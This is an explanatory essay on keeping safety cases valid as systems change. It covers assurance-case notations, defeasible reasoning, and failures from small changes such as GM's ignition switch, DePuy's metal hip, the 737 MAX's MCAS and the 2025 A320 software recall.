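# Incremental safety assurance for changing systems, and whether it needs formal methods

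## What it means to keep a safety case valid while a system changes

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. A safety case is an assurance case for safety. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, lists standards for cars, railways, nuclear installations and military aircraft that require or recommend a safety case. Under these standards, the case should match the current system.

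That expectation is hard to meet because a safety case describes a system at one moment, typically when its makers submit it to a certification authority. Afterwards the makers update the software, swap a part for a cheaper one, or sell the product to customers who use it differently. Someone then has to decide how much of the old argument still holds. Incremental assurance means keeping or extending the existing case instead of writing a new one. Engineers do this routinely, but they disagree about whether their usual practice is sound and whether making it sound requires formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

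### What an assurance case contains

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned and compelling argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The argument covers only that application and environment, so showing that a device is safe on a hospital ward does not show that it is safe in an ambulance.

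For concreteness, take a drastically simplified case for an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate:

- Top claim: the pump is acceptably safe for adult patients on a hospital ward.
- Subclaim A: the pump never exceeds the dose rate that the nurse has set. Evidence: a report of dosing tests.
- Subclaim B: the pump sounds an alarm within ten seconds if the line is blocked. Evidence: bench measurements of the alarm.
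- Assumption: overdose and unnoticed blockage are the only credible hazards.

The argument step from the two subclaims to the top claim depends on the assumption, because a pump could satisfy both subclaims and still electrocute the patient. The standard defines an assumption as a statement that the writer has deliberately left unsubstantiated, and its own example, "All credible hazards have been identified", has the same form as the assumption here. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, instead want such a statement to be a claim in its own right, supported by evidence similar to a hazard analysis.

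Now suppose the manufacturer adds a wireless link so that nurses can set the dose from another room. The assumption becomes false, because an outsider might now be able to set the dose. The dosing tests and alarm measurements are still on file, though, and neither subclaim mentions wireless. Keeping the case valid means noticing the false assumption, working out which claims it affects, and repairing them.

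The demand for an explicit argument, as opposed to a stack of test reports, goes back to the 1970s by Bloomfield and Rushby's account. In the 1990s engineers began to organise the argument itself around claims, and two notations from that period remain the common ones. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. It is a diagram in which rectangles hold the claims, parallelograms describe the reasoning, circles point to evidence, and ovals marked "A" hold assumptions. Loops are illegal, so no claim can end up supporting itself. The consultancy Adelard developed the other notation, which Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes with samples such as the claim "Unit testing is complete" and the argument "argue by considering safety of subsystems". The vocabularies differ but translate easily:

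| Element | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that needs support | goal | claim |
| The reasoning that joins lower statements to a higher one | strategy | argument |
| A pointer to a test, analysis or record | solution | evidence |
| A condition on which the reasoning depends | assumption | side claim, in Bloomfield and Rushby's variant |

Neither notation makes an argument good. The GSN standard states that the diagram documents what its author asserts, and that the reader still has to decide whether to believe it.

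### Three senses of "incremental"

Writers on the subject use "incremental" for three activities, and a method that works for one may not help with another.

The most common situation is reuse after a design change. In *Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?* (2015), Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues describe engineers who have a safety argument, hazard analyses and test data for the previous version of a product. The engineers judge the change small, or the two versions similar enough, so they reuse this material and concentrate on what is different. Cassano and colleagues think the practice as it stands is often unsound, because a local change can affect safety anywhere in the system.

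Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) use "incremental" in a different sense in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*. The system can stay the same while confidence in it changes as evidence arrives. Their small example is a sorting routine and the doubt that it contains a defect. A code inspection and unit tests of the routine in isolation are already available. The case includes a rule that these two together justify only moderate confidence, because inspection and testing cannot prove the absence of defects. The diagram also includes a formal proof, marked "unavailable". Supplying the proof would raise confidence, so the case also shows what evidence to collect next. New evidence can also lower confidence, since reports of misbehaviour from field trials would strengthen the doubt.

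Some researchers have automated this updating for systems in operation. The result is usually called a *dynamic safety case*, an idea that *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces to Denney and colleagues. A later version by the same group uses Bayes' rule to update prior probabilities from counts of events during operation, then re-estimates operational risk from the updated probabilities.

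Bloomfield and Rushby use "continuous incremental assurance" for a third activity, building the case alongside the design. They say developers see assurance as something that slows innovation and comes after the real work. Assurance that begins with the earliest sketches can influence the design, but the case will then have many gaps for months. They propose a software tool that would mark each gap in the reasoning with an unsupported claim amounting to "something missing here", as a reminder in the diagram. Their later summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), sets out when such a case is finished. Every branch must end in evidence, an assumption or a risk that the developers have knowingly accepted, and any objection still unanswered must be among those accepted risks.

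The sorting routine shows why these should be kept separate. Adding a proof to an unchanged routine leaves the inspection and the tests as valid as they were. If somebody edits the routine, though, the inspection, the tests and the proof are all about the old version, and we have to ask whether they still count as evidence for the new one. This question arises only when evidence is reused, and most of the argument about soundness is about reuse.

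### Why engineers do not start afresh

Almost nobody writes a new safety case for each version of a system, though that would be the obvious way to avoid doubtful reuse. The reason has to do with how engineers design things. Walter Vincenti, an engineer and historian of aeronautics, distinguished normal from radical design, and Cassano and colleagues borrow the distinction. A design is normal if its makers know and use both an operational principle ("how the device works") and a normal configuration, which is the general shape and arrangement that the field agrees best embodies the principle. A design is radical if one or both are largely unknown, or if its makers set them aside.

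For example, before the jet, an aircraft engine designer took for granted that the engine would have pistons, burn gasoline and run on a four-stroke cycle, with its cylinders arranged in a circle if air-cooled and in rows if liquid-cooled. The designer's job, often very demanding, was to get more power out of less weight. The builders of the first turbojets could take almost none of this for granted. Vincenti considered normal design "by far the bulk" of everyday engineering. Cassano and colleagues say the same of cars, most of which reuse or extend parts of earlier cars. Their example of a radical design, in 2015, was the autonomous car.

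In normal design, most of the product carries over from one version to the next, and so does most of what its makers have learned about its dangers. Discarding that knowledge with each release would be wasteful and expensive. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, reported on behalf of a consortium of British avionics firms that for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertifying a system depended on the size and complexity of the whole system, and hardly at all on the size of the change. For many changes, the cost approached or exceeded that of the original certification. The consortium wanted the cost to be proportional to the change.

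Let the first certification cost *C*, and let the system change *n* times over its life. If certifying each change costs about as much as the original certification, the total is (1 + *n*)*C*. If each costs only a fraction *f* of the original, the total is (1 + *nf*)*C*. With ten changes and a made-up *f* of 0.05, the totals are 11*C* and 1.5*C*. Fenn and colleagues drew the two cost curves without figures, from analyses inside the member companies. Their process for incremental certification was still under development in 2007, so the saving was only an ambition, though the complaint about cost is easy to believe. High fixed costs also encourage operators to save up changes and certify them in batches, which can delay safety fixes. The consortium hoped to make batching less necessary.

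Cassano and colleagues criticize reuse, but they do not recommend starting from scratch either. They say that starting from scratch may be viable where designs seldom change, but that it is economically and logistically infeasible for cars and medical devices, which change often. They hope for a middle way in which an explicit safety case shows which old material a change affects.

Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on safety case maintenance from 2000 to 2020 and found that safety engineers in industry still updated safety cases by hand, at considerable expense and with frequent mistakes. Standards such as ISO 26262, for road vehicles, recommend first finding what the change affects and then updating the case, but they give no concrete technique for doing so. Jaradat and Bate point out in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* that even a seemingly minor change can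 have a major impact on a safety case, because its elements depend so heavily on one another.

### How fast systems now change

All of this was already a problem when people wrote every line of a new version, and AI has since made new versions much quicker to produce. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such case. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, its 535,496 lines of code were moved in 11 days from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig leaves to the programmer. Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work, which used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic,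 which owns Bun, and so has an interest in the comparison, but even half that time would be far longer than 11 days.

Bun's team could also reuse its tests as evidence, because they are written in TypeScript and could run against both the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests, and merged the new code only after the whole suite passed on every platform.

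The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig did necessary work inside an assertion, which is a check that a condition holds. Zig ran that work in every build, but Rust leaves the equivalent check, and any work inside it, out of the builds that go to users. As a result, a feature that reloads web pages during development broke for some users, even though developers' own builds ran fine.

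Bun is a tool for programmers, and a regression of this kind injures nobody, but the timing is relevant to safety-critical work. At Bun's rate, a team that needs three months to revise a safety case by hand could see the code replaced eight times before it finished. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act with some independence, argues that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system and people in charge of changing it, and that the pace of change may now make these cases difficult to maintain by hand. Systems that contain AI models can also change in more ways. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, new data and connections to new tools, any of which can invalidate earlier evidence.

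### What formal methods might be necessary for

If reusing a safety case by hand is error-prone and starting again is impractical, incremental assurance may seem to need formal methods. That claim can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always say which they mean.

A rigorous argument has explicit premises and steps that a reader can check, in ordinary or formal language. Cassano and colleagues ask for this much rigour in safety arguments. They say the logic need not be formal, but "it must be a logic nonetheless". Bloomfield and Rushby ask for something similar when they treat a case in plain English as an approximation to a valid proof, with premises that are plausible instead of certain. For the infusion pump, a rigorous argument would state the assumption about hazards and exactly what follows from it.

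*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) argues that safety arguments should be formal, so that a machine can check them, when a company sells a family of related products. Finding out what a change has compromised in an informal case is laborious and error-prone, and for a product family the manual analysis soon becomes intractable. Software can do this analysis mechanically if the case is formal. Because this reasoning depends on scale, it applies most strongly to large product families.

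One question is whether engineers must formally verify the system itself, which means proving mathematically that a model of it or its code meets a precise specification. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework for autonomous systems that links each claim in a GSN diagram to the formal models that support it. After a change, the framework follows those links and classifies the claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers then regenerate the evidence for the affected claims.

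A formal argument is rigorous by definition, but many rigorous arguments are not formal. Verifying the system is separate from making the argument rigorous or formal. The pump's manufacturer could write its case in careful English and support subclaim A with a machine-checked proof about the dosing software. Or it could translate the entire argument into logic, have a computer check every step, and use only bench measurements as evidence.

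## Judging whether a small change is small for safety

Reuse of a safety case usually begins with someone deciding that a change is minor. Cassano and colleagues think engineers often decide this on the wrong grounds, assuming that a change that touches little of the design must also be small for safety. Cassano and colleagues argue against that assumption from the logic of safety arguments and from the way hazards arise. Their examples are an ignition switch and an artificial hip, though the records on both products differ from their account in places.

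### Two good arguments can fail together

In classical logic, which mathematicians use in proofs, a new premise never destroys an old conclusion. If conclusion *A* follows from a set of premises *P*, and *B* follows from *Q*, then both follow from all the premises together:

*P* ⊢ *A* and *Q* ⊢ *B*, so *P* ∪ *Q* ⊢ *A* ∧ *B*

Here ⊢ means "proves". Anyone can join two such arguments without rereading either. Cassano and colleagues say that safety arguments lack this property because their steps are defeasible, meaning that the conclusion normally follows but new information can overturn it. For example, "The alarm passed its bench tests, so it will sound when the line blocks" is a sensible step, but many things could stop the alarm from sounding even if the test report is true.

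Suppose two teams each add an argument to the case for the infusion pump:

- Power team: on a low battery, the pump shuts off everything except the motor, so the patient keeps receiving the drug for another hour.
- Alarm team: the alarm sounded within ten seconds in every bench test, so a nurse will find out about a blocked line in time.

Each team's argument is reasonable alone, but together they fail because the alarm has no power when the battery is low. If the designers keep the alarm running, the battery may no longer last the hour, which puts the power team's conclusion in doubt. Someone has to read both arguments to find this conflict, and reuse is supposed to make that reading unnecessary.

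One could fairly blame the way the alarm team wrote its argument. If the team adds the premise "the alarm has power", the step comes much closer to a deductive one, and a reader comparing the two arguments can see that the power team's design makes the premise false. The problem therefore affects only arguments with unstated exceptions, but in practice nearly all arguments have them, because a team can write down only the exceptions it has thought of. Cassano and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which each piece of safety material states the conditions it relies on, as in the rely/guarantee contracts of formal methods.

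"Unsound" here means that a method doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, though most of its conclusions may still be true. Cassano and colleagues concede that things appear to run smoothly when experienced safety engineers pay enough attention to the effects of a change. They complain that an outsider can't check this, so everyone else has to trust "safety gurus".

### A local change can create a distant hazard

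The argument about hazards starts from how people build a safety case. They break a general claim, such as "the car protects its occupants in a crash", into claims about the crash sensor, the airbags, the wiring and so on. The breakdown is correct only if they know how these parts interact and how the interactions can fail.

A new part can satisfy every claim made about the old one and still affect its neighbours through a property that no claim mentions, such as its heat, its weight or the force needed to turn it. This can happen because the engineers had the old part in mind when they broke the safety case down into claims about parts. Cassano and colleagues call the results of such unexpected interactions emergent properties, and they conclude that whoever replaces a part must reassess the safety of the whole design.

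Read literally, this would rule out incremental assurance. But Cassano and colleagues hope for a middle way, in which an explicit safety case would let engineers confine the work to the affected claims, wherever those are in the system. On this reading, the argument shifts the burden of proof to whoever calls a change minor, because that is a claim about the whole system.

Cassano and colleagues support their view with two failures they chose as paradigms. Two failures can show that the danger is real, but not how often small changes go wrong.

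### GM's ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling about 2.6 million small cars because the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, and the driver could lose power steering and anti-lock brakes. According to a GM presentation published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), the airbags would not deploy unless the ignition was in "run". Another GM presentation published by the U.S. House of Representatives describes the typical crash, in which the car left the road or hit something small and shortly afterwards hit something bigger. Presumably the first jolt turned the key, so the airbags were off when the second came.

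Cassano and colleagues suggest a reason for the airbag rule. The software's designers "most likely" assumed that a car with its key in "accessory" was parked, and in a parked car a stray airbag could injure someone getting in. The GM presentation gives no reason for the rule, so this is conjecture, but it is plausible. If it's right, the software's safety depended on the stiffness of a mechanical switch.

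So far this is a good illustration of non-locality, but GM's 2006 change to the plunger, the small part that holds the key in position, corrected the weak switch. Cassano and colleagues say that GM started changing the plunger in 2006, and that the changes went wrong because the engineers concentrated on the specification of the switch and overlooked the rest of the car. However, a GM chronology from the U.S. House of Representatives lists a new plunger and spring in April 2006 with the note "effort increase", so this change made the key harder to turn. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured the torque needed to move the key from "run" to "accessory" as 9.24 newton-centimetres for a 2005 switch and 17.57 for a new replacement part. The weak switch was older, and the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* dates the decision to use its short plunger to 2001.

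GM said in its recall notice that the switch's torque may not have met the company's own specification. If it didn't, measuring the switch against that specification would have exposed the fault without an analysis of the whole car. In October 2004, GM received an internal report that the key took little effort to turn and might turn while driving, but it closed the report without action under a code meaning "part met requirements".

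Non-locality helps explain why GM took so long to understand the danger. In 2005 its investigators were looking into stalling engines, and GM did not assign an investigator to the airbags until August 2011. Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, examined the delay in an inquiry for GM that conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. According to his report (copy hosted by the Center for Auto Safety, 2016), engineers presented two possible "Best Solutions" in March 2005, neither of which involved improving the switch. Later that year GM advised dealers to fit an insert to the key and have customers lighten their key rings.

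The Valukas report leaves open whether the weak switch began as a "small" change from an earlier design, which Cassano and colleagues' account depends on. Valukas testified at the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that his task was to find out why the recall took so long. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complains that he interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision.

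The history of the stronger switch is better documented. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* summarizes the Valukas report's account of it. A GM engineer discussed a stronger spring and plunger with the supplier, Delphi, in late 2005 and approved the new design in April 2006. It went into production some time after 26 June, under the old part number. From then on, two switches had the same number, though one was almost twice as stiff as the other. Anyone at GM who compared crashes across model years was unknowingly comparing two designs. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), GM found out only when an expert for a law firm suing the company X-rayed switches from two model years. Delphi confirmed the change in October 2013.

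GM is a case of incremental change gone wrong, though not quite the one that Cassano and colleagues describe. An engineer made a small change that improved new cars, but the part number stayed the same, which made it harder for the engineer's colleagues to see what was wrong with the old ones.

### DePuy's metal hip

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. In 2005 DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, introduced an all-metal hip implant this way. Cassano and colleagues say that its predecessor was made of metal and plastic, and that the all-metal version went through no clinical trials or additional tests. In patients the metal eroded and released particles into the blood and the tissue around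 the joint, causing severe pain. According to Kim, writing for the University of California, the rate of repair surgery for metal-on-metal implants was often at least four times that for traditional hip replacements.

Both implants were artificial joints that worked in the same way, so the new one counted as normal design. But the change of material altered which materials rubbed together, and therefore what ended up in the patient's body. Experience with the older implant could provide little evidence about these effects.

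*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the device's ancestry back more than five decades through 95 earlier devices. These included 15 femoral heads and sleeves (the ball side of the joint) and 52 acetabular components (the socket side).

Small differences can add up over such a history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version of an implant wears 5% faster than the one before, and that reviewers accept 5% as negligible every time. After ten versions the wear is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original rate. Nobody has ever approved an increase of 63%. "Substantially equivalent" is not a transitive relation: *A* can be equivalent to *B*, and *B* to *C*, while *A* and *C* are quite different. (The real ancestry is a branching family tree, so one shouldn't imagine 95 steps in a line.)

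Cassano and colleagues assume that a history like this could go wrong even with "impeccable initial safety artifacts", meaning sound tests and analyses of the first device. Ardaugh and colleagues describe a worse situation in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. They explain that the 510(k) process isn't meant to evaluate safety and effectiveness. Nobody had assessed many of the predicates for either, and some had gone out of use after poor results. A manufacturer could therefore inherit a conclusion with no evidence behind it. According to the abstract, makers could also claim equivalence to *parts* of earlier devices. This raises the problem of combining arguments again, since a ball and a socket that each have a good record may still make a bad joint.

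Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, explain why such a device could use this route at all. Congress had always intended devices in the highest risk class to go through premarket approval, a stricter review, and in 1990 it told the FDA to schedule the transition. The FDA still hadn't finished it in December 2012. The hip case therefore shows a weakness in the rule at least as much as in anybody's reasoning. DePuy had to show that the new implant resembled an old one, and it could do that truthfully without establishing that the implant was safe.

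### Boeing's 737 MAX

A function on Boeing's 737 MAX changed during development, after engineers had begun to assess it. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

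The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS movement, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause one, together with the other cockpit warnings it would trigger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found the same year that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the 2016 revision to the US Federal Aviation Administration, and that key certification engineers there were unaware of the revision.

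Going from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees changes only one number in an existing function. The importance of the change depended on factors other than the number itself, namely the speed of the aircraft, the single sensor and what pilots would do when faced with many alarms at once.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched down and lost about 100 feet. The NTSB reported in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) that four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) took over from another. These computers control the surfaces that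 pitch and roll the aircraft.

Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the problem, so airlines had to go back to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this mandatory the same day. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*, some 6,000 aircraft were affected, a little over half of the roughly 11,300 in operation.

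Airbus had introduced L104 to make the aircraft safer, and FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes it as designed to protect against loss of control in flight. An assessor who leaned towards approving it for that reason would have been wrong.

Airbus has not said publicly what the new version lacked. The NTSB refers to a concern with the software's design as a "possible contributing factor", while EASA says more directly that a software update introduced the susceptibility.

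The best-informed guess is that L104 added a function that the other redundant channels did not cross-check, and that the software didn't protect the function's data well enough (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*). A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer, turning a 0 into a 1. Error-correcting memory repairs some of these flips, but not those inside the processor. The main defence is redundancy. For example, three channels can do the same calculation and vote, so that two correct channels outvote a corrupted one. Software can add further protection. In the Airbus A380's landing gear, which Daniels worked on, the program kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, and could restore a damaged copy from a good one.

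The safety specialist Ladkin (2025) raised two other possibilities in a mailing list post, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. The L104 hardware might have been more sensitive, or L104 might contain a new conditional action that corrupted data could trigger. Airbus' instructions are evidence against a hardware difference, at least for computers that accept new software directly, because mechanics loaded L103+ onto the same unit in those cases. The second possibility is close to what Daniels suspects.

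If Daniels is right, this is a purer example of non-locality than the ignition switch. The new function could have done its own job correctly, and every old protection could have remained in place. A claim such as "a flipped bit cannot move the elevator" would have been true of L103+ because engineers had protected everything that could move the elevator. L104 would then have made the claim false by adding an unprotected function that could also move the elevator.

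Reverting worked because Airbus did not have to understand the fault fully first. It only had to know that L103+ did not have the fault, and L103+ was already approved and had a record in service. Reverting took three hours of labour per aircraft. The National (2025) reported that about two thirds of the affected jets only needed to return to the earlier software, while hundreds might need new hardware and weeks on the ground.

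Reverting to an old version is also a change, however, and it is safe only if nothing else has come to depend on the new one. Airbus told operators to disregard certain restrictions in the parts catalogue on which computers were interchangeable. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, required airlines to amend the flight manuals.

### Questions to ask before accepting "minor change"

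An assessor who receives a change labelled "minor" could start with these questions:

- *What else relies on the property that is changing?* The torque of GM's switch looks like a matter of how the key feels. Someone who listed everything that depended on the key staying in "run" would have come to the airbags.
- *Which version did the last real assessment cover?* The comparison should be with that version, even if many small steps lie in between. For the hip, an assessor going back through the predicates might have found no such version. For MCAS, it meant comparing the final function with the one in the original hazard analysis, at both speeds and with the sensor failed.
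- *Do the old protections cover the new function?* It isn't enough that they are still there. If Daniels' guess about L104 is correct, this question would have found the fault.
- *Is the change minor in every configuration?* Airbus' first alert covered all the newer-engine A320s, A319s and A321s with L104. It covered older-engine aircraft with L104 only if they had upturned wingtips or an active function that reduces the load on the wings. Airbus did not explain the distinction, but since the worst case was structural overload, the wings are a plausible reason. The same software in the same computer was acceptable on one aircraft and not on another.
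- *Will people be able to tell the old version from the new one?* L104 and L103+ have different part numbers, so a mechanic could tell from the number which version a computer had. GM's two switches had the same number, and it took an X-ray to tell them apart.

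## Writing the argument so that a change shows where it matters

Engineers can find what relies on a changing part much more easily if someone wrote it down when the safety case was first built. The infusion pump's alarm team relied on the battery but never mentioned it. Engineers can record such dependencies as premises and doubts in the argument, or as contracts between parts of the system.

### Moving the doubt into a premise

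Most steps in a safety case are defeasible, because the subclaims make the parent claim likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want every step to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the premises are. (Bloomfield and Rushby revised the paper in August 2025, but only to correct typos and add a note on recent work.) They get there by adding a side-claim, an extra premise that closes the gap between the subclaims and the parent:

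*W* ∧ *A* ∧ *B* ⊃ *C*

Here ⊃ means "implies". For the pump, *C* is the top claim that it is acceptably safe, *A* is the claim about dose rate and *B* is the claim about the alarm. The side-claim *W* would be that overdose and unnoticed blockage are the only credible hazards, and that *A* and *B* deal with them both singly and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly ask for combinations to be covered when an argument goes hazard by hazard. A line could block while the battery is low, for example, so whoever defends *W* has a reason to compare the alarm team's design with the power team's.

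When the manufacturer adds a wireless link, *A* and *B* may stay true while *W* becomes false. A reviewer can then point to *W* and to the step that used it. If the original step had been "*A* and *B*, so the pump is probably safe", the reviewer would have no false premise to point to.

Adding *W* puts the doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete into a sentence that somebody can reread after every change. It doesn't remove any of that doubt, because even a diligent hazard analysis can miss something.

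This makes the argument rigorous without making it formal. The claims stay in English, and the software that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop treats each one as an indivisible unit. The software can check the structure, such as whether there is a single top claim and whether every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. People have to judge whether the premises are true and whether a side-claim closes the gap. More elaborate logic, such as a proof that a program meets its specification, is done outside the case and enters it as evidence.

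### Five kinds of step

Older notations let an author join claims in any way that seems reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, which they call building blocks. The pump examples below are made up.

| Block | What it does | Example for the pump | Side-claim it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe" becomes a stated limit on harmful failures | The limit captures what "acceptably safe" means on a ward |
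| Decomposition | Splits a claim over parts, hazards or periods | One subclaim for each hazard | The list of hazards is complete |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | "The pump limits the dose" becomes "the design limits the dose" | The pump matches the design |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Six seconds to detect a blockage plus two to sound the alarm makes eight | Nothing else adds delay |
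| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to an observation | A test report supports "the alarm sounded in every bench test" | The report is about this model of pump |

Because there are so few kinds of step, both the author and a reviewer returning after a change know what each step has to establish. For example, someone who alters the pump's circuit board can go to the substitution steps and check whether the pump still matches the design.

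Bloomfield and Rushby also split the use of evidence into two steps. The lower step supports a claim about "something measured", such as "the alarm sounded within ten seconds in every bench test". The upper step moves from there to "something useful", such as "the alarm will sound in time on the ward". This separation helps with change, though they don't dwell on this. If the manufacturer later redesigns the pump, the test report is still an accurate record of the bench tests, but the redesign undermines the upper step. When a safety case combines the two steps, readers can miss the problem because the report is still accurate.

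Large parts of a case can also come from ready-made subcases, which Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance theories. For example, a theory of sound testing would set out everything that can go wrong with a test campaign. Experts would review it once, separately from any product, and each new case would then only need to show that the theory applies.

### Keeping doubts on file

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished when it is indefeasible, which means the developers have examined and answered every credible doubt so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. This doesn't require certainty, and the developers may knowingly accept a residual doubt, such as that a system built to survive the failure of one sensor might lose two.

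Developers have to remove or reduce any residual doubt that by itself poses a risk above the threshold for concern. Smaller doubts can also add up. For example, when people review by hand the warnings that an automatic code checker could not settle, "10 might be OK, but not 100". If a system changes often, somebody should keep a running total, because ten releases that each add ten acceptable doubts bring the total to a hundred, even if no reviewer sees more than ten new ones at a time.

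A defeater is a specific reason to doubt something in the case, and the authors draw it as a node pointing at whatever it challenges. Diemert and colleagues distinguish defeaters by their target:

- A *rebutting* defeater attacks a claim. "The valve will open" is false if the valve is stuck.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks evidence. All the tests passed, but the system tested is not the one deployed.
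- An *undercutting* defeater attacks an inference. Resolving every listed doubt isn't enough if the list left one out.

They want doubts in the diagram because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find what they are looking for. Their example is the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Anyone reusing a safety case faces the same temptation, since the previous version usually has a good record too.

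Suppose a reviewer of the wireless pump raises a defeater against *W*, "an outsider could set the dose". Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, *W* and the top claim become unsupported even before anyone investigates, while *A* and *B* are unaffected. If the investigation confirms the doubt, the top claim is still unsupported, not false, because the step showed that the pump is safe if *W*, *A* and *B* all hold, not that it is unsafe if one of them fails. But the team must then change the argument or the pump instead of investigating further.

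Suppose the team adds encryption and argues that this refutes the defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping the refuted defeater in the case as commentary for later developers. If a colleague wants to remove the encryption two years later to save battery, the commentary shows which danger it was added to prevent.

### Leaving a place for evidence that has not arrived

A team that builds its safety case from the earliest design onwards, or expects field data later, needs to show what the case will look like when more evidence arrives. Diemert and colleagues offer a pattern that starts from a defeater and lists the evidence that would resolve it, including evidence nobody has yet. Written rules then set how much confidence each combination of evidence justifies, on a scale of unknown, low, moderate and high.

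For their sorting routine, one rule gives moderate confidence for the inspection and unit tests together, and a second raises it to high once there is also a formal proof. They set both rules before they knew whether they would get a proof, so when one arrives, nobody has to reopen the argument to decide how much confidence it adds.

The same diagram could handle an edit to the routine, although Diemert and colleagues don't take the example that far. A reviewer would attach the undermining defeater "this is not the code we delivered" to the inspection and the tests. Neither rule would apply, and confidence would be unknown. The rules themselves would still hold, so the team would know it had to repeat only the inspection and the tests.

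The larger example is based on a safety case for a Canadian air traffic control system. Controllers identify each aircraft by a code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace share one, the display could show one aircraft's altitude for the other. One doubt is that an arriving aircraft may bring a code already in use. The answer is that the system detects duplicates and people resolve them within a tolerable time. Software tests, simulations and historical field data support the claim about detection.

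The simulations raise another doubt, because they may not cover enough operating conditions. The engineers based the simulation scripts on real operations but had no analysis showing that the scripts covered the known hazardous scenarios. A rule allows only low confidence without that analysis. The low rating carries up through the argument, so confidence isn't high that the system detects duplicates in time or that the original doubt has been resolved. The diagram traces this limit to the missing analysis, four levels below the conclusion.

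The ratings are engineering judgements, and the pattern doesn't make them more accurate. Diemert and colleagues also don't settle how much residual doubt a piece of evidence can have and still count as good enough for a rule.

### Modules and contracts

Premises and defeaters show where a change matters within one argument. For a large system, engineers also want to know which parts of the argument they can leave alone. They can divide the case into modules, roughly one for each part of the design, and keep the links between modules few and explicit.

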